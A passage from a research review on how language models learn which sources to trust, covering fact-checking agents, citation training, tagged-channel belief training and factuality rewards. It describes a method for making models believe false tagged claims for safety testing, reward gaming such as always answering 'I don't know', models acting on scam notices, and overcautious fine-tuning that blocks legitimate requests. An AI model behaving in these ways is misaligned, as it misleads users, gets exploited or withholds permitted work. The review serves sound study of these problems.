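Good institutions also make mistakes, and raters can misjudge them. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how wrong ratings affect models that check claims. Each claim came with evidence from several sources, usually rated high or low. The researchers swapped the high and low ratings but left the evidence and source names unchanged. The models became less confident and asked for more evidence when ratings fell, and did the opposite when ratings rose. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models, and up to half of those in a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

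Su and colleagues think ratings should affect a model's confidence but never its verdict. That may be too strict, because if all the evidence comes from poor sources, it can be sensible to say that there isn't enough to decide. Most of the changes in verdict were to or from that answer. Switching between "supported" and "refuted" is harder to defend. In one example, the claim was that people had not practiced social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. All three sources suggested that they had. One model called the claim supported with 95% confidence, then called it refuted with the same confidence when a Facebook post's rating rose from low to high.

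To reduce this effect, the researchers trained models on each claim twice, once with the original ratings and once with the swapped ones, keeping the correct verdict the same. In a model with four billion weights, this made verdict changes 7% to 35% less common in four of six settings, without reducing accuracy. It had no detectable effect in a model twice that size. The method protects against wrong ratings by making verdicts depend less on all ratings, so it could also make correct ratings less useful when sources disagree.

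Someone also has to assign the ratings. Su's came from a media-rating service, a hand-written list of about 150 websites, and rules based on the last part of a web address. One wrong entry in such a list could affect thousands of answers. Giving the model web addresses instead of ratings avoids this problem because the model has to learn which sites are reliable. But like the model trained on rival newspapers, it might trust sites that repeat popular errors.

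### Remembering where a fact came from

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a small model to cite the document it had learned a fact from. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the model on all the documents, taught it to answer questions about half of them and cite the right identifier, and then tested it on the other half.

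The method worked best when the identifier followed every sentence. The model then answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% when the documents had no identifiers. When its answer was right, its first choice of citation was right 47.3% of the time. An identifier that appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly unless the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80%, so Khalifa and colleagues suggest using it only for sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

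*Cite Pretrain* (2025) found that attaching identifiers to documents was not enough to teach models to cite well when the documents were more varied. Models cited better after additional training in linking facts to documents and documents to facts. This training also made their answers more accurate, probably because it presented the same facts in more forms.

These experiments measured whether a model can name its source, not whether it believes good sources more than bad ones, since unreliable documents have identifiers too. But remembering the source may be a first step toward judging its claims, as it was for the five-year-olds who changed their minds in the Mido task. A similar test for models would be to train one to cite its documents, then teach it that some of their authors are unreliable, and see whether it drops those authors' claims.

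### Training trust in a marked channel

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to believe whatever appears inside a particular tag. They did this to help with safety testing, where researchers may want a model to believe something false, such as that nobody is testing it. Slocum's method of training on synthetic documents can also make a model believe false claims, but it requires a new round of training for each set of claims.

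In the new method, a claim appears inside the tag, followed by a document that treats it as true. For example, the tag might contain the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, followed by an essay mourning its loss. Training scores only the model's predictions of the document. After training the model on many false claims and some true ones, the researchers put a new false claim in the tag and asked the model questions about it. They counted the model as believing the claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt.

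On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The model could also use a new claim to make estimates and to reason about the claim's consequences. It held the belief less firmly than a model trained directly on the claim, and gave it up more often when a user objected.

Some of this increase came from the model no longer citing the prompt as the source of the claim. In a smaller test, the original model acted on tagged claims in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. To check whether the trained model still represented false claims as false while acting on them, Sutradhar and Roger decoded its internal activations into words. Words like "false" and "wrong" were about as rare for false tagged claims as for true ones, so it probably did not.

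This shows that training can make a model trust a marked channel even when the channel's contents are false. During training, the tag always agreed with the document that followed, so it was a perfect guide to what the model had to predict, and nothing rewarded the model for checking the tag against its other knowledge. With a suitable training rate, the trust was also specific to the tag, and the model was no more likely to believe the same claims when the tag was absent. The three-year-olds in the sticker game similarly trusted speech more than arrows.

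A developer could fill such a channel with carefully checked facts, but anyone else who could write to it could make the model believe a lie. Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool, not as something for models in public use.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a possible defense against forgery. A model that must infer the source from the text predicts the next token with probability

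p(token | text) = Σ p(token | text, source) × p(source | text)

where the sum covers all possible sources. The last factor is the model's guess about who wrote the text, and a writer can manipulate it. A few sentences in the style of the forum Reddit could make the model continue as if the whole text came from there. The proposed model instead receives information about the source through a separate input that the text cannot alter, which removes this factor. But the model can also fill in that input itself, based on the text, and a writer might then be able to influence it again. Nor can a separate input correct a label that was wrong from the start.

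### Removing poor sources

Developers can also keep unreliable text out of the training data, much as parents choose which books to have in the house. In Gao's experiments, training an ordinary model on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised its TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 37.8%. This increase could be due to chance, and the classifier did not check whether the documents were accurate.

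If repetition affects belief as in the earlier illustration, a filter would have to remove nearly all copies of a false claim. With 10,000 documents from a dubious source, a filter that removed nine out of ten would reduce belief from 86% to 18%. With 40,000 documents, the same filter would leave 4,000, and belief would be 55%. Developers can combine filtering with the remedy for repetition bias, which Schuster's team trained into a small model with only 1,275 examples.

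Removing all bad text may have a drawback. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion weights on the same clean web pages plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. The models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, but they were also better at recognizing toxicity. When the researchers then adjusted the models' activations to suppress toxicity, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none.

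This is suggestive, because children who had seen more false statements also gathered more evidence before believing a new one. But a model can often recognize toxic text, such as an insult, from its wording, while a false date looks just like a true one. So leaving false dates in the training data might teach a model the wrong dates without teaching it to spot them.

### Rewarding accurate answers

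Reinforcement learning can reward a model for being right. Young children get similar feedback when they look for a sticker and either find it or don't. For most questions, the hard part is deciding which answers are right, and researchers usually have another model compare the answers with web pages.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that simply rewarding the proportion of correct claims had bad side effects. Models gave shorter answers, because a single fact is easier to get right than fifty. Rewarding detail as well could make answers irrelevant. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said that he was an immigration lawyer and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore used the reward

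F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the checker supports. B is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality matter. Across six sets of questions, this training reduced the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while answers contained 23% more factual statements.

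Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. This cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed about the same. On short factual questions, the model gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it said "I don't know" more often. That reply always earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing, so the researchers had to penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Otherwise, it could have learned to give only that reply.

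These methods come closer to training models to be truthful than labels do, because they check whether a model's claims are correct. But they count a claim as correct if it agrees with the checker's sources. The all-or-nothing reward used up to ten web pages from a Google search for each question. If those pages repeat a myth, a model gets a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 for correcting it. The choice of which sources to trust therefore depends on the search engine rather than the model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by basing the reward on verified knowledge that the original model could already express, but this limits what the reward can teach.

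A model can also become more accurate in this way without learning anything about sources, because it answers without seeing any documents. Su's experiment comes closer to testing whether models learn about sources, since the models saw rated sources and earned rewards for correct verdicts and for citing evidence. This training made the eight-billion-weight model's verdicts depend more on the ratings. Swapping the ratings changed 15.0% of its confident verdicts, up from 10.5%, but accuracy did not improve. This may be because every training claim that came with a low-rated source was false. A model could therefore earn rewards by treating a low rating as a sign of falsehood, much as Song's models learned to favor a shop that usually had the better product.

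Many models now act on what they read, so researchers have begun to measure actions as well as answers. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models false notices asking for things like payments or passwords, along with a user's request to deal with them. Even when the models had just rated a notice as untrustworthy, they carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. They may have been obeying the user rather than believing the notice, since removing the direct request reduced harmful actions.

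Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on 249 false notices, which the models learned to refuse, and 249 genuine ones. The models became less likely to act on real scams and false claims that they had not seen in training. The protection was weaker when nobody first asked them to rate the notice, and the models sometimes failed to carry out legitimate requests. A simple warning in the prompt reduced harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of genuine requests that the model carried out from 89% to 48%.
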